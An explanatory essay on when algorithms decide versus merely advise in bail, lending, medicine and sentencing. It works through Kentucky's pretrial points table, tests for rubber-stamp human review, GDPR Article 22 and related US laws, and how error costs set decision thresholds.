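# Algorithms that decide and algorithms that advise in medicine, lending, bail and sentencing

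## What it means for an algorithm to decide or to advise

Hospitals, lenders and courts use algorithms to estimate whether a patient has a disease, a borrower will default, or a defendant will come back to court. A determinative system is an algorithm whose output settles the outcome unless someone takes a separate step to undo it. An advisory system is an algorithm whose output goes to a person who has the authority and the practical ability to decide otherwise. The same formula can serve in either role, depending on what people do with the result and what the affected person (the patient, borrower, defendant or prisoner) can do afterwards.

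### One defendant, thirteen points

Kentucky's 2011 pretrial system is a good first case because its whole algorithm fits on a page. It was a risk assessment instrument, a scoring tool that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or reoffend. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reprints the version that Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013, which had twelve yes-or-no questions with points attached. A pretrial officer, a court employee who interviewed people after they were booked into jail, added up the points.

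Suppose police arrest a man there in August 2011 on a misdemeanour charge. (The man is hypothetical, but the table is real.) He has another case open. He also has one old misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date in that case. He works full time and has lived at the same address for three years. The address doesn't help him, because the officer could answer "yes" only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's own phone, confirmed it, and only four pick up.

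| Question | Points if yes | Points if no | This man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months? | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Verified means of support? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New offence while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Active warrant for failure to appear, or an earlier failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanour? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
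| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanour convictions? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Prior felony convictions? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent crime convictions? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse (apparently three or more related convictions in five years)? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| On probation or parole from a felony conviction? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
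| Total | | | 13 |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so he is a moderate risk, at the top of that range. He would still have been a moderate risk, with 11 points, if a fifth friend had answered. If he had been out of work with nobody supporting him, his score would have been 14, which counted as high risk.

Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer phoned the judge and gave the risk level, "moderate", without the number or the arithmetic behind it. Albright listened to eight sample calls that the state had posted online by 2019. The calls covered the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and an account of the incident that quoted the police report. The defendant was not on the line, no prosecutor had yet reviewed the charge, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

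The judge still decided whether the man with 13 points went home or stayed in jail. *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes in force from 8 June, required a court to consider whether the defendant was a flight risk, unlikely to appear for trial, or likely to be a danger to the public. If he posed a moderate risk, the court "shall release" him on his own promise to return or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing up front. The court also had to consider conditions such as GPS monitoring, drug testing or closer supervision. The duty to release depended on the risk the defendant posed, and the section did not mention the points table. Under a later wording of the statutes, the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment". Albright adds that a judge who still wanted money bail only had to give the officer a reason, and that "flight risk"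 was enough.

An adverse decision denies, delays or worsens something for the affected person. In bail, it denies liberty before any conviction. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) recounts the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can cost someone a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Sentencing comes after conviction and determines whether the person goes to prison and for how long. In medicine, a missed disease goes untreated, while a false alarm can lead to treatment that does harm. When treatment is scarce, a patient ranked low may go without it. In mortgage lending, a denial can keep a family from buying a home, and a family wrongly denied never gets the chance to show it would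 have repaid the loan.

### Four arrangements

Albright sorts decision systems into four arrangements, from the least reliant on algorithms to the most.

1. The decision-maker gets no algorithmic information. A loan officer reads an application and some pay slips and makes up her own mind.
2. The decision-maker gets a prediction. A psychiatrist sees an estimate of how likely a patient is to harm himself, with no action attached, and decides whether to admit him.
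3. The decision-maker gets a prediction and a recommendation. A lender's software estimates the chance of default, company policy recommends refusing applicants on the wrong side of a cut-off, and an employee makes the final call.
4. A rule dictates the outcome. Robinson, Sassaman and Stevenson (2018), in *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, describe a first screening in Kentucky that picks out a large group of defendants for "immediate and automatic release".

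People tend to confuse risk scores with recommendations. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely an event is. A recommendation is an action that someone proposes on the basis of the score, and the score alone never implies it. A defendant who scores thirteen points could be released, released with an ankle monitor, or held. Someone has to choose among these actions. In Kentucky the legislature did so in June 2011, when it attached "no money bail" to low and moderate scores.

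Before that date, Kentucky used the second arrangement, at least in part. Officers could choose whether to mention the risk level, and Albright estimates that it came up in about 80% of cases. Judges' decisions changed after the June law moved the state to the third arrangement, even though the formula stayed the same. The automatic release that Robinson and colleagues describe belongs to the fourth arrangement, but only for release. Failing the screening does not by itself send anyone to jail.

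Much of the research showing that algorithms outperform people compares the first arrangement with the fourth. Courts and lenders often use the second or third, where a better prediction helps only if it changes what the human does.

### What counts as an algorithm

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2025 report, defines an algorithm as "an abstract, formalised description of a computational procedure". This definition doesn't require a computer, so it includes a points table that an officer fills in by hand and a written rule that makes no prediction. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Pretrial Risk Assessment 101* describes bond schedules, which set a dollar amount for release according to the charge and often let people pay and leave before anyone has screened them for risk. A bond schedule is a very simple algorithm, but it can determine the outcome.

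The instruments that courts use are mostly closer to the points table than to modern machine learning, in which a computer works out the shape of the formula from data. Kentucky's pretrial agency fitted its table with a regression, a statistical method for estimating how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome. The Public Safety Assessment, which replaced it in 2013, adds up whole-number weights on nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and found only one real deployment of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The company that sells COMPAS, the best-known commercial instrument, publishes little about how it works, so outsiders have to infer it and disagree about the answer. Albright calls it a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi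 cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum.

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in prose, are at the other extreme. They can recommend a course of action without producing any score or cut-off for a reviewer to inspect. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that research on decision aids mostly explains how users come to trust a system, and offers much less on how to tell whether a specific recommendation deserves that trust.

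### From data to appeal

Several steps connect the facts about a person to what happens to him, and different people control them. For the man with 13 points, the steps are as follows.

| Link | In Kentucky, 2011 | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Twelve answers, some of which needed outside confirmation | The pretrial officer |
| Score | 13 points | The fixed weights in the table |
| Threshold | 14 and above is "high" | The table's designers, in advance |
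| Recommendation | No money bail | The legislature |
| Decision | Release, or money bail | The judge |
| Appeal | A second look if he has not paid within 24 hours | The judge, after the officer tells the court |

A threshold is the score at which the recommended or automatic action changes. "Appeal" here means any way to reopen the outcome. In Kentucky, the first opportunity came when the officer told the court that the defendant was still in jail, and the judge could then change the bail. The next usually came at the defendant's first court appearance.

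*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assigns symbols to the middle of this chain. The prediction is *y*, the recommended decision is D̄(*y*), and the actual decision is D(*z*), where *z* indicates whether the judge had the algorithm's help. Separate symbols make it easier to see that a legislature can change the recommendation rule D̄ without changing the prediction *y*, as Kentucky's did, and that a judge can ignore both.

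The table also shows why "does the algorithm decide?" is often a bad question to ask about a whole system. Kentucky's instrument was advisory at the decision link, but it determined the result at the score and threshold links, because the judge received one word and not a number they could question. The judge saw the same "moderate" for a man with 6 points and a man with 13. The two points for the unconfirmed address were added whether or not the address was real, and a judge who never saw the total had little reason to ask about them.

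The same section of the statute contained another, much cruder algorithm. Each day in jail earned a defendant $100 of credit towards his bail, and once the credit covered the bail, the court had to order his release. A bail of $3,000 was covered after 30 days. The rule excluded people with certain convictions and anyone the court found to be a flight risk or a danger to others, but a judge who refused release on those grounds had to give the reasons in a written order. Judges could depart from either algorithm, but refusing release under the credit rule took more work than rejecting the recommendation, which they could do with two words on the phone.

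### Errors, and what people do with advice

A false positive means acting against or treating someone for whom the predicted event would not have occurred, such as jailing a defendant who would have come to court or treating a patient for a disease he did not have. A false negative means failing to act when the event does occur. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, meaning that data cannot settle it. They also warn against judging a system by the share of predictions it gets right. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that predicts "no reoffence" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time but fails to identify anyone who reoffends.

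According to the Pretrial Justice Institute, 68% of the people Virginia's instrument rated high risk came back to court and had no new arrest while on release. At that rate, a judge who detained everyone in that group would jail about two people who would have come back without a new arrest for every one who would not have.

Those numbers cover only people whom judges released, and nobody knows how the others would have behaved. This is an example of the problem of selective labels, which arises when outcomes are visible only for people who were released, approved or tested. It affects anyone who checks an algorithm against the record. It also affects decision-makers, as McKay points out, because a judge or lender gets blamed for a lenient decision that goes wrong and never finds out about a harsh one that did. That pushes them towards harshness, whether or not they use an algorithm.

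A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the event. A score can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, because halving every probability leaves the order unchanged. Researchers usually report ranking ability as the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, which is useful but far from certain for any one defendant. They add that very few validation studies report calibration. Kentucky's judges could not have checked it anyway, because "moderate" meant only that a defendant was riskier than a "low" one and gave no probability.

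A person who makes the final decision can override the algorithm by departing from its recommendation. The Pretrial Justice Institute treats overrides as normal and wants officials to document their reasons. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept an automated output without enough checking. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives two reasons for this. People may lack the time, context or skills to do anything else, or they may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. More training might help with the first problem, but it probably won't do much about the second.

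People can also rely too little on algorithms. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* cites research in which users did so after seeing algorithms make mistakes. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models a judge who responds less to predictions as errors accumulate, and who can also respond less as the share of "high risk" predictions grows and strains her capacity to act on them. These are modelling assumptions rather than findings, but they are plausible, and they imply that the same tool could nearly determine decisions in one courtroom and have almost no effect in another.

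Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The Kentucky judge plainly had the authority, but it is much less clear whether a few minutes on the phone and the word "moderate" gave the judge enough time and information.

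## How to tell whether a system decides or advises

Classifying a real system requires looking at how it runs from day to day. Kentucky's statute left bail to the judge, but we can't tell from a statute whether a judge who hears one word over the phone uses that authority. Six questions cover most of what to check: who has formal authority, what happens if nobody acts, what the reviewer sees, how long a review takes, what extra work or penalties the reviewer faces for an override, and how often reviewers override.

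A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. It buys a credit score for each applicant from an outside company. Its own software recommends refusing anyone who scores under 600 and approving everyone else, and an employee then clicks "confirm" or "change". Staff confirm 98% of the recommendations, each in under a minute.

### Six questions

| Question | Where to look | The lender |
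|---|---|---|
| Who has formal authority? | Statutes, contracts, company policy | The employee |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The software's settings | The application waits in a queue |
| What does the reviewer see? | The screen itself | Name, loan amount, score and recommendation (payslips are in another system) |
| How long does a review take? | Time stamps | Usually about 40 seconds |
| What does an override cost the reviewer? | Forms, sign-offs, performance targets | A written reason and a manager's approval |
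| How often do reviewers override? | Decision logs | 200 times in 10,000 |

The best first question is what happens if nobody acts, because the answer can settle whether the system decides or advises. If refusals go out without anyone acting, the system is determinative for refusals, regardless of who is in charge under company policy. Someone who reverses a refusal the next day is undoing it in a separate step. At the invented lender, nothing goes out until an employee clicks, so the other questions still matter.

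The same system can decide some outcomes and advise on others, as with Kentucky's automatic release. A lender could likewise issue approvals automatically but have a person review refusals. Its software would then decide approvals and perhaps only advise on refusals.

Formal authority to overrule a system is easy to check, but having it doesn't prove much. If company policy forbids an employee to depart from the recommendation, the employee is only passing it on. If policy allows departures, or if the law reserves the decision for a professional, as some insurance review laws do, the person still needs the means to use that authority.

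Whether a system decides or advises depends a lot on what the employee using it sees. An employee who sees only the score has no basis for disagreeing with it. If a lender keeps payslips in a separate system, for example, its staff would have to open them there to find out that an applicant started a better-paid job last month. Watching an employee work through twenty files will probably show more about what staff look at than reading the training manual.

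An average review time can hide how reviewers divide their time among files. An employee who spends ten seconds on each of nine files and five minutes on the tenth averages 39 seconds, and that could be a sensible way to work. But the lender's staff confirmed all 9,800 of those files in under a minute each. So nobody read a file carefully and then agreed with the software, which is odd, because careful reading should sometimes end in agreement.

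The effort an override takes matters only in comparison with the effort of confirming. At the lender, confirming a recommendation takes one click, while changing it takes a written reason and a manager. Employees also risk blame when they override, because their name is on the decision if the loan goes bad. Written reasons are still useful, and the lender could ask for a sentence either way so that agreeing is no longer the easy option.

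A system is determinative for any outcome that takes effect when nobody acts. If a person has to act but lacks the authority, information or time to decide differently, the system is determinative in practice. If the person has all three, it is advisory. The override rate is a final check on the other answers.

### Why 98% agreement proves nothing by itself

The lender's staff change 2% of the software's recommendations. The software may be good enough that only 2% needed changing, or many more may have needed it and the staff missed them.

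Let *e* be the share of recommendations that a careful reviewer with the whole file would reverse. Let *c* be the share of those that staff do reverse, and *f* the share of sound recommendations that they reverse by mistake. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The decision log records the number on the left of the equation, but the three quantities on the right are unknown, so very different offices can produce the same 200 overrides a month.

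| Office | Recommendations that needed changing | Staff changed | Staff missed | Sound ones changed by mistake | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful staff | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Poor software, passive staff | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 0 | 200 |
| Mediocre software, staff who override at random | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 180 | 200 |

An override rate of zero suggests that the system is deciding, but doesn't prove it. A guide for businesses on Mondaq, a legal news site, suggests that if the human never departs from the recommendation, that "may support an inference of rubber-stamping". But the human could also have agreed every time because the cases were easy.

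Planting errors is the most direct way to distinguish the two explanations. The lender could add 50 fictitious files with a known mistake to the queue, such as an income of €42,000 entered as €4,200, and count how many the staff catch. Careful staff would catch nearly all of them, passive staff about five, and random staff about one. If staff almost never reverse a sound recommendation, dividing the override rate by the catch rate also gives a rough value for *e*. For example, a 2% override rate and a 10% catch rate imply that about 20% of recommendations needed changing. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, though, because someone who spots a missing zero may still miss an unusual but reliable source of income.

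Rereading confirmed files is another way to test whether staff read them. An experienced underwriter, someone who assesses loan applications for a living, could reread 500 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the score. She would want to reverse almost none in the office with careful staff, about 92 in the one with passive staff, and about 50 in the one with random staff. She can be wrong too, and because of selective labels nobody will find out whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. But 92 disagreements in 500 would be hard to explain if the staff had been reading the files.

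Some evidence takes almost no effort to collect. The software's logs could show whether staff ever open the payslips, and whether they spend longer on applicants who score 598 or 603. Written reasons for overrides also help, because a reason like "new job, payslip attached" shows that the employee used information the score didn't include.

Lenders sometimes change their thresholds, and each change can help show whether staff defer to the software. Suppose this lender raises its cut-off from 600 to 620. The software now recommends refusing applicants who score 610, although nothing about them has changed. Staff who weigh the whole file would still approve many of them, while staff who defer to the software would go from approving about 98% of them to refusing about 98%. Judges' decisions in Kentucky also changed when the June 2011 law added a recommendation. This shows that the recommendation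 influenced the judges, but not that they had stopped using their own judgment, since they may have had good reasons to listen to the legislature.

### Five legal tests

Legal definitions of an automated decision use similar criteria but set different thresholds. The table applies five of them to two versions of the lender, one whose staff only click to confirm the algorithm's output and one whose staff really check it. It assumes that each law covers the lender's loans; a real lender would have to look at the exemptions first.

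| Rule | What triggers it | Staff only click | Staff really check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | A significant decision "based solely on automated processing" | Probably covered | Probably not covered | In force, with an amendment pending |
| SCHUFA ruling on Article 22 (EU) | The lender "draws strongly" on another company's score | The score itself is probably covered | Depends on how much weight staff give the score | Settled case law since December 2023 |
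| Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | A significant automated decision | Probably covered, but allowed with safeguards | Probably not covered | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Automated decision rules (California) | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Final, with duties from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Technology that "materially influences" the decision | Covered | Probably covered | Duties from 1 January 2027, with limits on enforcement |

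None of these tests depends on whether the software counts as AI. A fixed credit-score cut-off of 600 can meet them as easily as a neural network can.

### "Based solely on automated processing"

The European rule began with a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it through a 1995 EU directive to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

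Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal easily meets the last condition, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Whether Article 22 covers the lender's refusal therefore depends on whether it was based "solely" on automated processing.

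Read literally, that word would exempt the lender, because a human clicks every time. Europe's data protection authorities rejected this reading in their 2017 guidelines, which require meaningful human involvement and "not a token review". The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), added detail in a March 2025 draft. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to exercise it when warranted. An office with few overrides would therefore pass if few recommendations needed changing, but staff who changed 200 would fail if they missed another 1,800 that needed it.

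If the lender's staff only click to confirm the algorithm's refusals, Article 22 of the GDPR probably covers those refusals. Spending forty seconds on an application, with the payslips stored in another system, doesn't look like a meaningful review. To argue otherwise, the lender would need evidence such as tests showing that staff reliably catch planted errors.

Article 22 still allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Under the 2017 guidelines, Article 22 is a prohibition, so the lender must comply even if no applicant invokes it.

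However, a company can avoid Article 22 by having a person review each refusal, and it has an incentive to keep that review cursory because careful review costs more. The ban on token review is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if a regulator finds out what the reviewer did in those 40 seconds.

### When the score is the decision

The lender buys its scores from another company, and those scores can count as decisions even if the company seems only to advise. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau whose scores other businesses use to judge whether people will pay. Rijo explains that in a ruling of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

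Without the ruling, the lender could point to the employee who formally made the decision, the bureau could say it had only supplied a number, and the applicant would have no automated decision to complain about. The ruling also means that the same score could count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another. The bureau can't tell which from its own files, so it has to know how its customers use its scores.

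If the invented lender's staff only click, the company that sold the score has probably made an automated decision about each person the lender refuses. The answer is less clear if they read every file and still agree with the score 98% of the time. They could have reached the same conclusions independently, so agreement alone doesn't show that the lender draws strongly on the score. The move from 600 to 620 would be better evidence, because it shows whether outcomes depend on the number or on the rest of the file.

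Authorities have kept applying Article 22 to credit checks since then. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under the article. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### The Uber fine

The largest application of Article 22 so far concerns Uber drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, reports the Dutch data protection authority's finding that Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated a driver's account when there was a suspicion of fraud or customer reviews were too low, and permanently deactivated it when reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income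 from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The AP handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers less about them than Article 13 of the GDPR requires. According to the Board, Uber has since stopped the violations.

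Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that only one GDPR fine has been larger than Uber's, the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 over data transfers. PPC Land puts the Uber fine at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover; the legal maximum is 4%.

The finding rests on the fact that a driver flagged by the software could no longer work, even though nobody had acted. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

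Uber disputes much of this. It told Sterling that its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge a suspension. It said the fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding about low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected (126 in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021).

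The denial about permanent deactivation is the most important of these for classifying the system. This is a factual dispute, and Uber's records from the time should show whether a person acted before each account closed. The chance to challenge a suspension matters to drivers, but it doesn't change who or what imposed the suspension, and a driver who gets his account back has still lost his Uber earnings for the time he was suspended. The figure of 126 is relevant to the size of the fine, but it covers only low-rating cases from a single year and leaves out the fraud suspensions.

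Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision. Even if the AP wins, the case may not help much with the invented lender. The AP found no human involvement at all, so the courts could uphold the fine without deciding how much human review is enough.

### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described this as a shift away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval that the first compromise text from member state governments in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the new structure.

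A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right. But it appears to keep a narrower change to the exception for contracts, under which a company could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. This change doesn't affect the word "solely". The invented lender already employs people who could decide on loans, so an applicant today can argue that automated refusals aren't necessary for the contract. The May wording would make that argument much weaker.

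EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two adopt a text.

### The UK, California and Colorado

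The UK has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Rijo reports that the new articles permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, unless the decisions involve special category data, which includes data on health and ethnicity. A UK lender whose staff only click through the algorithm's decisions could therefore remove that step and refuse applicants automatically, as long as it provides the safeguards and uses ordinary financial data. An EU lender would first need one of the three exceptions. A UK hospital gains much less, because its decisions almost always involve health data.

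California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those about housing, financial services and healthcare. According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a person counts as a human reviewer under the rules only if she understands the output, weighs it, considers other relevant facts and has the power to overturn it. The invented lender's staff have that power, but they can hardly consider relevant information that isn't on their screen, so the rules probably cover the system. The lender could take the system outside the rules by showing staff the payslips, training them to interpret the score and giving them time to consider both.

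The guide on Mondaq argues that California and the EU apply largely the same test, since the EU's regulators and some of its courts have read a similar requirement into "solely". The consequences differ, though. A company under California's rules must give notice before using the system and must usually let people opt out, although it can avoid some opt-outs by offering a qualifying human appeal. These duties begin on 1 January 2027 for systems already in use. The state's separate risk assessment requirement already applies.

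Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI law in May 2026, is the broadest of the five. It covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" consequential decisions, and according to Mondaq's guide, even genuine, independent review doesn't necessarily take a system outside the law. A score that staff read before every loan decision very likely influences the result, however long they spend checking the file, so a lender gains nothing by hiring people just to click through decisions. But a lender with excellent reviewers has much the same duties as one with none, including a plain-language notice after an adverse decision, so the law gives it little reason to pay for better review.

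Colorado's duties also begin on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce them straight away. The US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against the original law in April 2026, and on 27 April the court approved an agreed order that limits enforcement of both that law and its replacement. According to The Legal 500, the state's attorney general can't investigate or take enforcement action over any violation that occurs earlier than 14 days after the court rules on the plaintiff's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The plaintiff has 28 days to file that request after Colorado adopts its final regulations, which the state was still drafting in the autumn.

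If Colorado adopted them on 15 December, for example, the plaintiff would have until 12 January to file, and the court would then need time to rule. The order doesn't strike down the law, so the lender would still have to comply on 1 January. But if the lender ignored the law that day, the attorney general couldn't open an investigation.

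## How a score becomes an outcome: setting the threshold

Two courts can use the same risk score and jail very different numbers of people because they act on it at different thresholds. A sensible threshold depends on how likely the event is and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a defendant has probability *r* of being arrested again if the judge releases him. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (jailing him when he would not have been arrested again) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (releasing him when he will be arrested again). Assume for now that correct decisions have no cost.

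If the judge jails him, she is wrong with probability 1 − *r*, so the expected cost is (1 − *r*) × C_FP. If she releases him, the expected cost is *r* × C_FN. Jail is worth it when

(1 − *r*) × C_FP ≤ *r* × C_FN

Moving the terms with *r* to one side gives

*r* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general formula in which correct decisions can also have costs. Each C is then how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same person.

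Elkan discusses a lending dataset in which a bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. With those figures, the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is at least 1/6, or about 17%. Some of the people it refuses have an 83% chance of repaying. The calculation includes the profit the bank loses by refusing them, but not their own losses, such as being unable to buy a home.

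Doctors use the same rule in a different form. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

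The rule works only if the score is a well-calibrated probability, and many courts never get one. *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, describes a US federal pretrial tool with five risk levels. Fewer than 20% of people at level 5 face a new charge while on release, but a judge might assume that the level means a risk of 80% to 100%. If her threshold were 50%, she would then jail everyone at that level by mistake.

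### A thousand defendants

Consider 1,000 hypothetical defendants with a perfectly calibrated score.

| Risk of a new arrest | People | Would have a new arrest | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 310 | 690 |

One county treats a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive, while another treats a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative.

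| Cost ratio | Threshold | Jailed | Jailed, would have had no new arrest | Released, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative four times as bad | 20% | 600 | 330 | 40 |
| False positive twice as bad | 67% | 100 | 20 | 230 |

The first county wrongly jails 330 people and the second wrongly jails 20, but the second has 190 more new arrests. Both use the same perfectly calibrated scores, so the whole difference comes from how each county weighs wrongly jailing someone against a new arrest.

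Real estimates of the ratio vary even more. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites criminal justice estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. At 2.6, the threshold is about 28%, and a county would jail the same 600 people as the first county. At 15, the threshold is about 6%, and the county would jail all 1,000, including the 690 who would have had no new arrest.

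### Who sets the costs

In a determinative system, whoever sets the threshold also sets the weight of a false negative relative to a false positive, usually in advance and for everyone, though they may never have thought about it. A threshold of *t* implies that a false negative is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive, so a 10% threshold implies that it is nine times as bad. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms implicitly use 50%, which treats the two errors as equally bad. A hospital that left its diagnostic software at 50% would be treating a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm, and few doctors would agree with that.

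The designers of a determinative system can let the costs vary from case to case, but they have to specify how. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank's possible loss from card fraud grows with the size of the payment. The bank can therefore reasonably decline a large payment that is probably legitimate while approving a small one with the same probability of fraud.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) apply the formula to bail in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They have policymakers choose a constant *c*, the number of prevented violent crimes that would offset detaining one person, and show that the best rule is then to detain anyone whose risk is at least *c*. This gives the same weight to every violent crime and the same weight to every detention. They acknowledge that both assumptions are simplifications, and say that the weights for individual cases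 are often hard to estimate.

In an advisory system, the person who makes the decision chooses case by case how much weight to give each kind of error. A judge can decide that jail would be worse for a man who cares for his mother than for a man with the same score who lives alone. Another judge might ignore the mother, and neither has to say how she weighed the errors. So a defendant's chance of going to jail may depend on which judge he gets. A weighting that a judge never states is also harder to challenge than one that a legislature has written down.

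Most advisory systems also include some of their designers' judgments about how bad each kind of error is, because someone had to decide, as in Kentucky, how much risk to label "high".

### Why calibration does not give equal error rates

A score can be equally well calibrated for two groups and still make more false positives in one of them. Chouldechova explains this with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

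FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who have the event.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who have the event.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the event whom the score did not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the event whom the score flagged anyway.

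Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the event | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, with the event (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, without the event | 200 | 120 |
| People without the event | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

A flagged person has a 60% chance of the event in either group. But someone who would never have had the event is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. This is because the first group has more flags, and so more mistaken ones, spread over fewer people who would not have had the event.

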